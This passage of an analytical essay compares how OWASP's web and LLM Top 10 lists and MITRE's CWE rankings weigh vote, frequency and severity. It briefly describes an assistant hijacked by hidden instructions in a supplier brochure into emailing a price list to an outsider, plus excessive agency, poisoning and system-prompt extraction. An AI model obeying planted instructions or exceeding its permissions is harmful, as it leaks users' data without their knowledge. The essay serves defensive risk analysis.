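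If the number of occurrences had decided the order, supply chain failures would have come last, so the complaint is wrong about this category, at least if prevalence means a count. But prevalence can also mean an incidence rate, and Socket, a company that sells supply chain security, points out that the category had the highest average rate, at 5.19%. (OWASP gives 5.19% in its text and 5.72% in its table.) The category can have the fewest occurrences and the highest rate because OWASP assigned it only five or six CWEs, and on average contributors tested only 27% of applications for each one.

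Broken access control leads the list despite having the lowest average impact of the top four, so the third place of supply chain failures also doesn't show that OWASP puts impact first. The impact score for supply chain failures is based on 11 CVE records, compared with more than 62,000 for injection. Replacing one of those 11 records that scores 5 with one that scores 10 would raise the average by almost half a point. In 2021 the predecessor category had no CVE records, and OWASP gave it a default score of 5.0 for both exploitability and impact.

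The shortage of records has more to do with how people classify flaws than with how rare supply chain failures are. When researchers found the severe flaw Log4Shell in Log4j, a widely used logging component, it received a CVE record as a flaw in Log4j. The many applications that kept using the old version did not each receive one. OWASP's grouping adds to the shortage, because one of the category's CWEs, CWE-1035, is MITRE's entry for OWASP's own 2017 category on vulnerable components. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A03:2025*, the entry for the new category, prohibits users from mapping real vulnerabilities to that category. If the same rule applies to CWE-1035, no correctly classified CVE record can contribute to that part of the score.

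That leaves the survey as the main reason for the high rank. Aram Hovsepyan, an OWASP contributor, put the number of respondents at 221 in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. Fortuna's *OWASP's Biggest Signal in Years* gives 225 and reports that 106 of 212 ranked supply chain failures first. The category's weighted score was nearly double the runner-up's. Janca remembers 100% support, which may be true of including the category on the list but not of ranking it first.

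Half of all first choices is strong support, but the survey had fewer than half as many respondents as the 2017 one, and OWASP did not select them at random. They probably also had recent attacks in mind. In 2025 thieves stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by compromising its wallet software, and a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The survey is the only OWASP input through which such incidents can directly affect the ranking. It therefore makes up for a gap in the test data, but it may give too much weight to whatever has been in the news.

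David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk*, thinks the rise of supply chain failures and misconfiguration vindicates combining data with a survey, because traditional testing couldn't fully capture these emerging threats. That is a fair defence for supply chain failures. Bader also takes the long stability of some categories as a sign that the community correctly identified the persistent problems. It could equally mean that the industry keeps testing for the same things.

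### What the tests miss

OWASP acknowledges that its results are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically. The results are also old by the time the list appears. OWASP planned to accept test results from 2021 to the end of 2024 for an edition first made public in November 2025. Late in the process, Janca recruited two or three more vendors, who supplied about two million records, so a handful of companies can change the dataset considerably. Two vendors may well have tested the same application, and nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million applications are duplicates.

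NVISO, whose testers usually work without access to the source code, regards only broken access control, injection and authentication failures as the core of an ordinary penetration test. Insecure design and logging failures fall outside NVISO's usual scope. Widening the supply chain category gave these testers nothing more to test, because they can look for outdated components but seldom see how a company builds its software. The OWASP list's leaders answer this kind of criticism with the survey, which can put an untestable weakness on the list but can't measure how common it is.

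Even for weaknesses that tools cover, the results may be far too low. Janca told Stack Overflow that Katie Paxton-Fear, a specialist in testing APIs, had found an access control problem in every API she had tested. One expert's record isn't comparable with an average rate of 3.74% per CWE across millions of applications, and her clients may be unusual. But we would expect such a contrast if tools miss flaws that depend on what each user should be allowed to do.

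Lack of data also kept AI-generated code out of the ten. OWASP discusses it in a separate entry, "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code", alongside memory safety and application resilience. Janca said the team had no data showing that such code caused significantly more risk than human-written code, but added the entry because of community feedback and professional experience. The test results OWASP collects couldn't easily have supplied that evidence, because a scanner that finds an injection flaw doesn't show whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the faulty line.

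Janca would rather have reports written after security incidents. Such reports could show who or what introduced a flaw, whether it came from a third-party component and whether attackers used it. "What I care about is what is getting in," she told Stack Overflow, rather than what a scanner finds. Her criticism of the method is more basic than most outsiders' criticisms. She intends to ask for incident reports before the next edition.

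She doubts that many companies will agree. Most of those she advises don't know how many incidents they have had or what the incidents cost. When she asked an audience of application security specialists whether their organisations were having software security incidents, perhaps a third raised their hands, and she suspected the rest hadn't noticed theirs. Published breach reports also pose a problem, because they classify attacks differently than she would. Several well-known "supply chain attacks" began when somebody compromised an individual developer, and Janca would count those as attacks on a person.

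## The CWE Top 25: frequency multiplied by severity

MITRE ranks the CWE Top 25 by a published formula, which OWASP's recent web lists lack, so anyone with the data can check the order. The list ranks individual weaknesses, such as SQL injection, instead of broad categories, and it uses no survey. The current edition came out in December 2025. MITRE counts disclosed vulnerabilities whether or not anybody has exploited them, although CISA's announcement, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), described the entries as "the most critical weaknesses adversaries exploit".

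For the 2025 edition, MITRE took the 39,080 CVE records published between June 1, 2024 and June 1, 2025 and gave each weakness two scores:

frequency = (its records − fewest records) / (most records − fewest records)

severity = (its average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

danger score = frequency × severity × 100

A record can list several weaknesses as root causes, and it counts towards each of them. "Fewest" and "most" refer to the rarest and most common weaknesses in the data. A weakness's average CVSS is the mean overall score of its records. MITRE used only CVSS versions 3.0 and 3.1, so it didn't have to mix old and new scores as OWASP did.

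In a hypothetical dataset, the number of records per weakness ranges from 1 to 4,001, and CVSS scores range from 2 to 10. One weakness is common and moderately severe, and another is rare and severe.

| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Danger score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, moderate | 2,001 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.0 |
| Rare, severe | 101 | 9.6 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 2.4 |

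The common weakness has ten times the danger score of the rare one, because its frequency score is 20 times as high and the rare weakness's severity score is less than twice as high. If every record of the rare weakness had a CVSS score of 10, its danger score would be only 2.5. At its present severity, the rare weakness would need more than 1,050 records to match the common one's danger score.

Real weaknesses in MITRE's *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* show the same pattern. Cross-site scripting came second with 3,564 records and an average CVSS of 5.80. Expression language injection, in which an attacker's input runs as code inside a web page's template, averaged 9.05 but came 30th because it had only 128 records. Even with the maximum average of 10, it would have scored about 3.56, just below the 3.58 that earned 25th place. Severity can still decide the order when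 record counts are close. Out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes past the end of its allocated memory, had 15% fewer records than cross-site scripting but came first with an average of 8.22.

Developers may often make a mistake that few people discover. MITRE gives rarely discovered weaknesses low scores, arguing that a mistake developers don't make doesn't belong on the list. But it acknowledges that researchers and their tools find some kinds of weakness much more easily than others, and that CVE records seldom cover online services.

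### The NIST critique

*Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the formula balances frequency and severity as MITRE intended. Three of the four authors worked at NIST, whose vulnerability database MITRE was using. The team applied the formula to 17,308 CVE records from 2019, which covered 124 weaknesses, and produced a top list of every possible length. They then compared each list with lists of the same length ranked by frequency alone and by severity alone.

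MITRE's formula chose at most three weaknesses that the frequency list lacked, whatever the length of the lists. It chose as many as 23 that the severity list lacked. The formula's top 20 were exactly the 20 most frequent weaknesses and included only one of the ten most severe. The danger scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with frequency (1 would be a perfect match) and at most 0.25 with severity.

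The cause is how the two scores are distributed. Most weaknesses have few records and a handful have very many, so after normalisation nearly all the frequency scores lie close to zero. Severity scores are much more evenly spread. Galhardo and colleagues also found a smaller error in how MITRE normalises severity. It scales a weakness's *average* CVSS score against the lowest and highest scores of *individual* records, which averages never reach. That narrows the range of severity scores and reduces their influence further.

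Their correction takes the natural logarithm of the number of records twice, and normalises severity against the lowest and highest averages:

frequency = ln(ln(its records)) / ln(ln(most records))

severity = (its average CVSS − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

The score is again frequency times severity times 100, and a weakness with fewer than three records scores zero. In the invented example, the first logarithm turns 2,001 and 101 records into 7.60 and 4.62, and the second gives 2.03 and 1.53. Dividing by the value for 4,001 records gives frequency scores of 0.96 and 0.72, compared with 0.5 and 0.025 under the original formula. If the average CVSS of all weaknesses ranges from 4 to 10, the severity scores are 0.33 and 0.93. The rare weakness now ranks higher, with a score of 67 against 32 for the common one.

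Galhardo and colleagues also split the ranking into two lists of 20, one for broad weaknesses and one for specific ones, and counted the records of narrower weaknesses toward the broad ones above them. For a fair comparison, the fourth column below ranks only the specific weaknesses in MITRE's 2019 list.

| Weakness | Average CVSS | MITRE's 2019 rank | Rank among specific weaknesses | Corrected rank |
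| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection | 8.89 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 9.01 | 23 | 17 | 2 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 8.34 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Operating system command injection | 8.58 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 7.28 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5.83 | 2 | 1 | Below 20 |

Deserialization rose furthest, with just 83 records. Cross-site scripting had the most records of any weakness but dropped off the list. Its corrected score works out to about 14, compared with 38 for the weakness in 20th place. The list of broad weaknesses changed partly because of the new counting method. Its first entry, improper control of dynamically managed code resources, had 188 records but was named directly in only three of them.

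The critique shows that severity hardly affects MITRE's ranking, but it is less clear whether the correction improves the ranking. A mistake that is 20 times as common as another and half as damaging does ten times as much harm in total, so a ranking by expected harm should place it higher. MITRE's formula would therefore be sound if records measured how often attackers strike and CVSS measured losses. But CVSS scores differ by at most a factor of a hundred (from 0.1 to 10), while real losses range from nothing to the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit. The correction compresses frequency to match the already compressed severity scale, which gives the two about equal influence, but their product no longer estimates harm.

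Galhardo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for combining frequency and severity, and that deliberately favouring one might be more useful. Their correction also gives weight to very small counts. Integer underflow, a type of arithmetic error, had 18 records and ranked 20th among the specific weaknesses. Cross-site scripting had 87 times as many records, but its frequency score was less than twice as high.

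### MITRE's response

MITRE accepted the critique in 2021. It noted that cross-site scripting ranked second although it had the lowest average CVSS score of the 40 published weaknesses, and said it might choose a new metric for 2022. In *Supplemental Details* (2022), MITRE reported testing a version of the correction, which moved several Top 25 weaknesses down more than ten places. It listed the preference for frequency among the method's known biases and said it would consider changing the metric. It also described an alternative, the percentage of products with at least one record of a given weakness, which is close to OWASP's incidence rate.

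Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues (2021) repeated their earlier criticism in *A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses* and applied their own metric to ten years of data. MITRE still used the old formula in its *2023 CWE Top 25 Methodology* and in the 2025 edition, which ranks cross-site scripting first. The counts are still badly skewed. The security blogger Helme counted 7,303 vulnerabilities from cross-site scripting in 2025 and 317 from the least common weakness in the Top 25.

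MITRE did change how it sorted records in 2025. It had previously moved every record to the nearest entry in a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, but now it used the weaknesses that the records named. Improper privilege management dropped off the list with 219 records. Under the old method it would have had 633 and probably kept its place, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Heap-based buffer overflow, which MITRE had previously counted as out-of-bounds write, entered at 16th, while out-of-bounds write fell from second to fifth. None of these moves necessarily reflects a change in what developers did.

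The publisher with the most records under review, 1,884, often named both a specific weakness and its broader parent. MITRE counts every weakness a record names, so this inflated the totals for broad weaknesses until the team removed the parents. MITRE had asked publishers to check 9,468 doubtful records and got answers on 2,459. Because the formula is published, others can repeat the calculation, but people still have to decide how to classify each record.

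### The list of exploited weaknesses

MITRE also publishes a separate list that comes closer to what attackers do. It applies the same formula only to records in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). For the 2025 edition, that left 182 of the 39,080 records, fewer than one in 200. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* compares the two rankings, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) gives the number of exploited records for each weakness:

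| Weakness | Exploited records | Rank in exploited list | Rank in Top 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system command injection | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Use after free | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 4 | Below 10 | 2 |
| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | 0 | None | 3 |
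| Missing authorization | 0 | None | 4 |

(Use after free means that a program keeps using memory it has already released.) Two of the four highest-ranked weaknesses in the Top 25 had no exploited records. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploitation, had complained that the 2024 edition prioritized vulnerability counts without considering real attacks. The company has an interest in making this criticism, but MITRE's own figures support it.

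The zeros don't prove that attackers ignore these weaknesses. A basic CSRF attack starts outside the affected network and ends in a valid, authorised request, so defenders may see nothing unusual. MITRE says exploits involving authorisation can also be hard to detect. It also suggests that attackers prefer flaws that let them run code, and that scanners find some weaknesses easily, which would raise those weaknesses' rank in the Top 25.

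### Ranking from a few records

MITRE limited its list of exploited weaknesses to ten because it judged a top ten to be the most meaningful list it could offer. *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that after tenth place, a difference of one record can change a rank. The weakness in 11th place had only four records, and scores fell steeply from there.

Under this formula, a single record can change a weakness's score substantially when counts are small. The most common exploited weakness had 20 records. If the rarest had one, each extra record adds 1/19 to a weakness's frequency score and up to about five points to its score on the 100-point danger scale. In the 2021 Top 25, where the most common weakness had 3,564 records, an extra record added less than 0.03 points. At least four weaknesses had exactly four exploited records in 2025, among them SQL injection and unrestricted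 file upload. Only their average CVSS scores separated them, and one more exploited flaw would have put any of them ahead of the other three.

A list of ten still has this problem. In MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), every weakness from second to tenth had between four and seven records. The tenth had four, and according to that year's methodology the 11th also had four, so average severity alone decided which of them made the list. Code injection rose from 33rd to fourth that year with seven records. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026), it had seven again but ranked seventh. Use after free went from first to ninth and then back up to second.

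Some of this movement is probably chance. If exploited flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, a count of *n* typically varies by about √*n*, which is 2 for a count of 4. Even the order of the top two weaknesses in 2025 is uncertain. Operating system command injection had 20 records and use after free had 14. If each of those 34 records had been equally likely to involve either weakness, one would still have led by six or more nearly 40% of the time. Attacks also come in campaigns against one vendor's products, so the counts vary more than this model implies.

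The list includes every record CISA catalogued in that period, so as a description of those records it needs no allowance for random variation. The uncertainty matters when someone uses the list to decide what to defend next. Under the same simple model, it takes about 1,800 records to distinguish a weakness behind 10% of attacks from one behind 8%. With that many records, the expected gap is 36, twice its typical random variation of 18. The same calculation applies to the incident collection behind the latest LLM list.

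Classification errors add to the uncertainty. Of the 289 records MITRE examined for the first exploited list, in 2023, 57 had poor or conflicting information and another 25 had too little to classify. Feedback from the publishers changed the classification of 26 records, or 9%. If the same share of the 182 records in the 2025 list were reclassified, about 16 would change, and seven records were enough for tenth place. MITRE no longer analyzes every exploited record itself and instead relies on the publishers and on public classifications.

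MITRE did not rank hardware weaknesses, because data on them were even scarcer. Its first list of them, in 2021, relied on structured rounds of expert opinion, and MITRE (2021) conceded that this limited the list's scientific and statistical rigour. For the next edition, MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Methodology* (2025) describes a search of 4,112 entries from CVE records, vendors' advisories and research papers. Only 478 described a hardware flaw in enough detail to classify it.

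The working group drew up 36 candidates from those counts and a first poll of experts. It then asked experts to rate the candidates and received 18 valid responses. It ranked the candidates once by rating and once by count, added the two ranks, and kept those that passed a cut-off. It had no standard way to include severity. Although the method gave every candidate a score, MITRE did not order the published list by importance.

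## The OWASP LLM lists of 2023 to 2026: from a vote to a vote weighted with incidents

MITRE asked experts to help rank hardware weaknesses because it had too few records to rely on counts. OWASP's list for LLM applications began in a similar position. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out in 2023. Practitioners therefore chose the entries by vote, and their judgement also decided the 2025 edition. The third edition, published in August 2026, was the first to combine the vote with a count of recorded incidents.

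### Two editions made by vote

According to OWASP's introduction to the 2023 list, the team had nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. They wrote up 43 candidate threats in about a month, then cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. According to Trend Micro's Japanese guide to the list, *OWASPが提示するAIリスクのTop 10を読み解く* (2024), a light revision, version 1.1, followed in October 2023.

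For the second edition, published in November 2024 but dated 2025, the team surveyed practitioners about the existing entries and asked them to rank possible new ones. Wilson wanted to hear about emerging risks that might not yet appear in the project's data. Practitioners' judgement determined all ten places in the LLM list, whereas the survey for the web list, which has the same purpose, determines only two.

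The table uses the 2026 names and gives each entry's rank in the three editions.

| Entry | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Text that reaches the model changes what it does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
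| Supply chain | A third-party model, dataset or software package is unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampered training data changes how the model behaves | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge costs or exhaust computing capacity | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | A person or program acts on false but plausible output | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or tool descriptions meant to stay hidden | – | 7 | 8 |
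| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that finds documents for the model leaks them or returns planted text | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | An add-on accepts unsafe input from the model | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | Somebody copies the model | 10 | – | – |

Insecure plugin design and model theft left the list between 2023 and 2025, though most of their subject matter stayed. The 2025 entry on excessive agency covers much of insecure plugin design, since it includes any extension that a model can call. Unbounded consumption, which grew out of the 2023 entry on denial of service, now includes cloning a model by sending it many queries. The entry on overreliance, the habit of trusting a model's answers too readily, became one on misinformation.

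The community had requested both of the entries added in 2025. System prompt leakage, later renamed hidden context exposure, concerns the instructions that a developer places before every request. The notes to ITSPmagazine's podcast *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, which features two of the project's contributors, call it an emerging threat, and OWASP pointed to real exploits. The entry on vectors and embeddings covers applications like the assistant that retrieved the supplier's brochure. These applications convert documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and search for those closest to the user's question.

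Changes like these create work for anyone who has built procedures around the list. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a security vendor's guide, still covers version 1.1 entry by entry, and uses OWASP's exact names so that security teams can map them to their controls and risk registers. A team that did this mapping in 2023 has since had to reassign what it had filed under two of the ten headings and change the scope of several others.

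### How OWASP weighted the 2026 vote

For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a type of risk. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to factor into the decision.

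The vote counted for three-quarters of the weight and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leads chose this split because the list is meant to express a consensus and because one year of noisy data might mistakenly outweigh practitioners' judgment. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry "by a tier" where perception and evidence differed widely, but not enough for imperfect data to change the whole list.

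If the leads meant random variation by "noise", they had little to worry about. In the earlier example of one weakness behind 10% of incidents and another behind 8%, the expected counts in 6,639 records are 664 and 531. The gap of 133 is nearly four times its typical random variation of about 35. Clustered incidents would widen that variation, but OWASP still had far more data than MITRE had for its exploited list.

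A large collection does not, however, correct for records that never reach a database or that a classifier puts in the wrong category. MITRE's exploited list had both problems. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a detailed account by a seller of application security testing, gives an error rate for OWASP's classifiers.

The classifiers could not sort 1,075 records. If each incident belongs to one category, the category in 11th place can hold at most one eleventh of the 6,639 sorted records, or 603. The unsorted records therefore outnumber those in any category outside the top ten, and if many of them belonged to one such category, it could rank much higher by incidents.

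So there is a good case for not letting the incidents decide alone. But the vote has its own biases, which the leads' argument leaves out. Voters know the previous list, and prompt injection had already come first twice. Many experts in this field work for companies that sell protection against the risks they are ranking. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent*, points out that Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is chief AI officer of Exabeam, a security company. Nobody has shown that such interests affected the order, and a vote among hundreds of people is harder to steer than the web list was when two authors drafted it in 2017. Still, the quality of the incident data is only a reason to limit its weight, and doesn't establish that a quarter is the right weight.

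### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

OWASP (2026) dates the new list August 3. Some press accounts misreport the ranking. ReversingLabs reverses the order of unbounded consumption, which is sixth, and misinformation, which is seventh. Invicti calls excessive agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose four places. The table above uses the order in Eric's (2026) *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, which took it from OWASP's own document. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order. OWASP may have contributed to the confusion. On August 5, Eric found that the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, and the page had not changed by August 12.

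For four entries, there is some information about how the vote and the incidents compared:

| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Published rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | In close agreement with the incidents | In close agreement with the vote | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

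Misinformation is the only one of the four whose rank the incidents visibly changed. Voters may have thought of it as a chatbot misleading a user who should have been more careful. OWASP argues that a wrong answer does more damage now that models' output triggers actions in other systems. Invicti's example is a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability in a critical ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. Another explanation is that the voters were ranking security risks, while a database of AI harms also records failures that involve no attacker. In that case, the votes and the incidents would measure different things, and averaging them wouldn't make either more accurate.

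Excessive agency looks like the most reliable result because both the vote and the incident record support it. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that it was the risk on which expert judgement and the record agreed most clearly. Invicti says the same of sensitive information disclosure in one place and of excessive agency in another. OWASP says the entry rose because agent deployments are where damage actually occurs.

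Agents can cause more damage in total without each agent becoming more dangerous. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to its entry on excessive agency. It concludes that agents have spread and that a foreseen danger has become real. If the number of agents grows tenfold in a year and the number of incidents fivefold, excessive agency could rise in a ranking by incidents even though the rate per agent has halved. OWASP would need a denominator, such as the number of agents in use, to tell whether agents have become more dangerous or only more common.

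Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking on other grounds. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair its own security flaws only if it has enough freedom to act, so restricting agents may leave them less secure. His argument concerns the remedy more than the risk. The entry covers only permissions beyond what the task needs, and an agent could have broad freedom to edit code in a test environment without having access to the customer database.

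Unbounded consumption rose the most, probably partly because its definition changed. OWASP reframed the entry around what Invicti calls cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent stuck in a loop can use up a budget without any attacker. These accounts don't show whether votes or incidents raised the entry's rank.

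### Testing the arithmetic

The natural way to read "three-quarters vote, one quarter incidents" is as a weighted average of ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank by vote + 0.25 × rank by incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote and no better than 11th by incidents. With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, its combined rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, or 3.75 if it was 12th by incidents. A risk that ranked second on both would have a combined rank of 2 and would come first. Sensitive information disclosure had similar ranks on both, so it should have finished ahead of prompt injection unless it ranked about fourth on each, which would be odd for the entry that finished second.

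Under this rule, a lead of one place in the vote makes up for a deficit of three places in the incidents. Prompt injection would have led sensitive information disclosure by one place in the vote but trailed it by at least nine in the incidents, so it would have ranked lower overall. The same would have been true at any incident weight above 10%. If *w* is that weight, prompt injection's combined rank is 1 + 10*w*, while sensitive information disclosure's is at most 2.

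Misinformation, by contrast, fits the rule well. If it ranked ninth in the vote and second by incidents (both guesses based on OWASP's description), its combined rank would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to its published seventh place.

OWASP may have combined scores instead, which show how far one risk is ahead of another. The figures below are invented. Vote scores are out of 100, and each incident score is the risk's incident count divided by the highest count, times 100.

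| Entry | Vote score | Incidents | Incident score | Average of ranks | 75/25 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 95 (1st) | 50 (11th) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 71.9 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 (2nd) | 1,200 (2nd) | 60 | 2.0 | 67.5 |
| Misinformation | 25 (9th) | 2,000 (1st) | 100 | 7.0 | 43.8 |

Prompt injection now comes first because the vote counts three times as much as the incidents, so its 25-point lead in the vote outweighs its 57.5-point deficit in the incidents. If sensitive information disclosure had scored 80 in the vote instead of 70, its total would be 75 and it would overtake prompt injection. The published order is therefore possible if prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin.

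The leads' remark about tiers suggests another method. The vote could sort the entries into a top three, a middle four and a bottom three, and a wide gap between vote and incidents could then move an entry by one tier. Misinformation would rise from the bottom tier to the middle one and finish seventh or higher. But prompt injection would drop from the top tier to the middle one and finish fourth at best.

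Neither OWASP's announcement nor the accounts by Invicti and ReversingLabs give the vote totals, the number of incidents in each category, or the rule for combining the two. ReversingLabs says that the 75/25 balance determines every final rank. Invicti says that prompt injection stays first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count, which sounds more like an exception to that formula. Both statements can be true only if the combined scores put prompt injection first without an exception. A table of vote scores and incident counts would show whether they do.

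The weight given to incidents matters at least as much as the rule for combining the ranks. If the vote and the incidents counted equally and their ranks were averaged, prompt injection would score 6.0 and misinformation 5.5, assuming again that misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second by incidents. Misinformation would then outrank prompt injection, even though practitioners placed prompt injection first and misinformation near the bottom.

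### The defence effect

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to what its document calls a defence effect: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes this passage and adds that the entry would not have made the list on incidents alone. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign the defences are working.

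The idea is reasonable in principle. A bank with good locks may suffer few burglaries, and nobody would conclude that it could do without the locks. But defence is only one of the things that determine how many incidents a database contains:

recorded incidents = potential incidents × share that get past defences × share recorded under that category

Potential incidents are the attacks that would succeed if nobody defended against them. Fifty recorded prompt injections could come from any of these situations, again with invented figures:

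| Explanation | Potential incidents | Get past defences | Recorded as prompt injection | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong defences | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Few attacks | 100 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Poor recording | 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 50 |

If there are few attacks, perhaps because attackers find stolen passwords and unpatched servers easier to exploit, the voters have overestimated the risk. If recording is poor, the voters may be right, but the low counts are not due to the defences, and Invicti's claim that they mean "the defenses are working" would be dangerously wrong.

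Injections are probably recorded poorly. An injection in a company's own assistant will seldom get a CVE record. The victim may also never notice it, as in the brochure example, where the employee receives a normal answer while the assistant emails the price list to an outsider. When somebody does notice, the record may describe leaked data, and a classifier could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's phrase "clean exploits" hints at this problem, since an injection that forms one step of a longer attack doesn't fit neatly into one category.

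Statements from within the project cast doubt on the claim that defences are strong. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" two months before the list appeared. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If so, defences can't explain a lack of incidents by that route.

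These statements don't refute the defence effect, because a team can limit the damage without making the model any harder to fool. Without its email tool, the assistant can't email out the price list, even if the model follows the hidden instruction every time. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every available mitigation lowers the probability of an injection without bringing it to zero. Injection can therefore remain unsolved and still cause few incidents.

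Several kinds of evidence could distinguish between the explanations. If defences are responsible, companies' logs should contain many blocked attempts for each successful one, and companies that spend little on protection should have markedly more incidents per application. Many more attacks should succeed in tests with the same defences switched off. Prompt injections should make up a much larger share of well-defended companies' private bug reports than of the public databases. There is no sign in the accounts of the 2026 list that OWASP compared any of these.

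Measurements would also show how large a correction prompt injection deserves. Ignoring gaps in recording, the number of incidents there would be without defences is

recorded incidents / (1 − share that defences stop)

With 50 recorded incidents, the corrected count is 500 if defences stop 90% of attacks, 1,000 if they stop 95% and 5,000 if they stop 99%. A guess about the defences can therefore put a rarely recorded risk almost anywhere on the list. The other nine entries would need the same correction. Developers have been checking untrusted data before a browser or database uses it for decades, so defences presumably reduce the number of incidents from improper output handling too. That entry fell from fifth to tenth, though Patel warned against concluding that output handling had become safe.

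OWASP also has to decide whether the list should rank risks such as prompt injection by how dangerous they are before anyone defends against them, or by the danger that remains afterwards. The first ranking suits a newcomer with no protection, while the second suits an established team deciding what to buy next. OWASP's web list is closer to the second, because an application in which a defence has removed the flaw doesn't add to the incidence rate. The LLM list could reasonably use the first to help newcomers, as long as it did so for every entry.

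The defence effect can excuse too much. Many recorded injections would have supported first place, but OWASP attributes the low count to defenders' hard work. When the vote and the incidents disagreed about misinformation, OWASP instead treated the incidents as a correction to the vote. Both judgements may be right. But people usually work hardest against what they fear most, so a supporter of the vote could explain away a low count for any risk that practitioners fear. The explanation becomes testable only if OWASP says beforehand what it expects, for example that recorded misinformation will decline as teams start checking models' answers.

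### What first place means for spending

Even if prompt injection belongs in first place, a team should not necessarily spend most on preventing it. The leads advise developers to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach. Limiting a model's reach is a remedy for excessive agency, the third entry, and it also reduces the harm from prompt injection.

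Eric compared the recommended remedies for all ten entries. For six of them, including prompt injection, the main remedies reduced to three measures: giving the model the fewest permissions it needs, having the application rather than the model decide who may do what, and checking output before another program uses it. The other four needed measures such as tracing where a model or dataset came from, or setting spending limits. OWASP's own diagram also sorts the entries by their role in an attack, not by rank. For a team with a limited budget, a measure that covers six entries may be the best purchase even if none of them ranks first.

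### How stable the order is

Ten categories kept their places on the LLM list from 2025 to 2026, allowing for the renamed one, so it is possible to measure how much the order changed. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the difference *d* between each entry's old and new rank:

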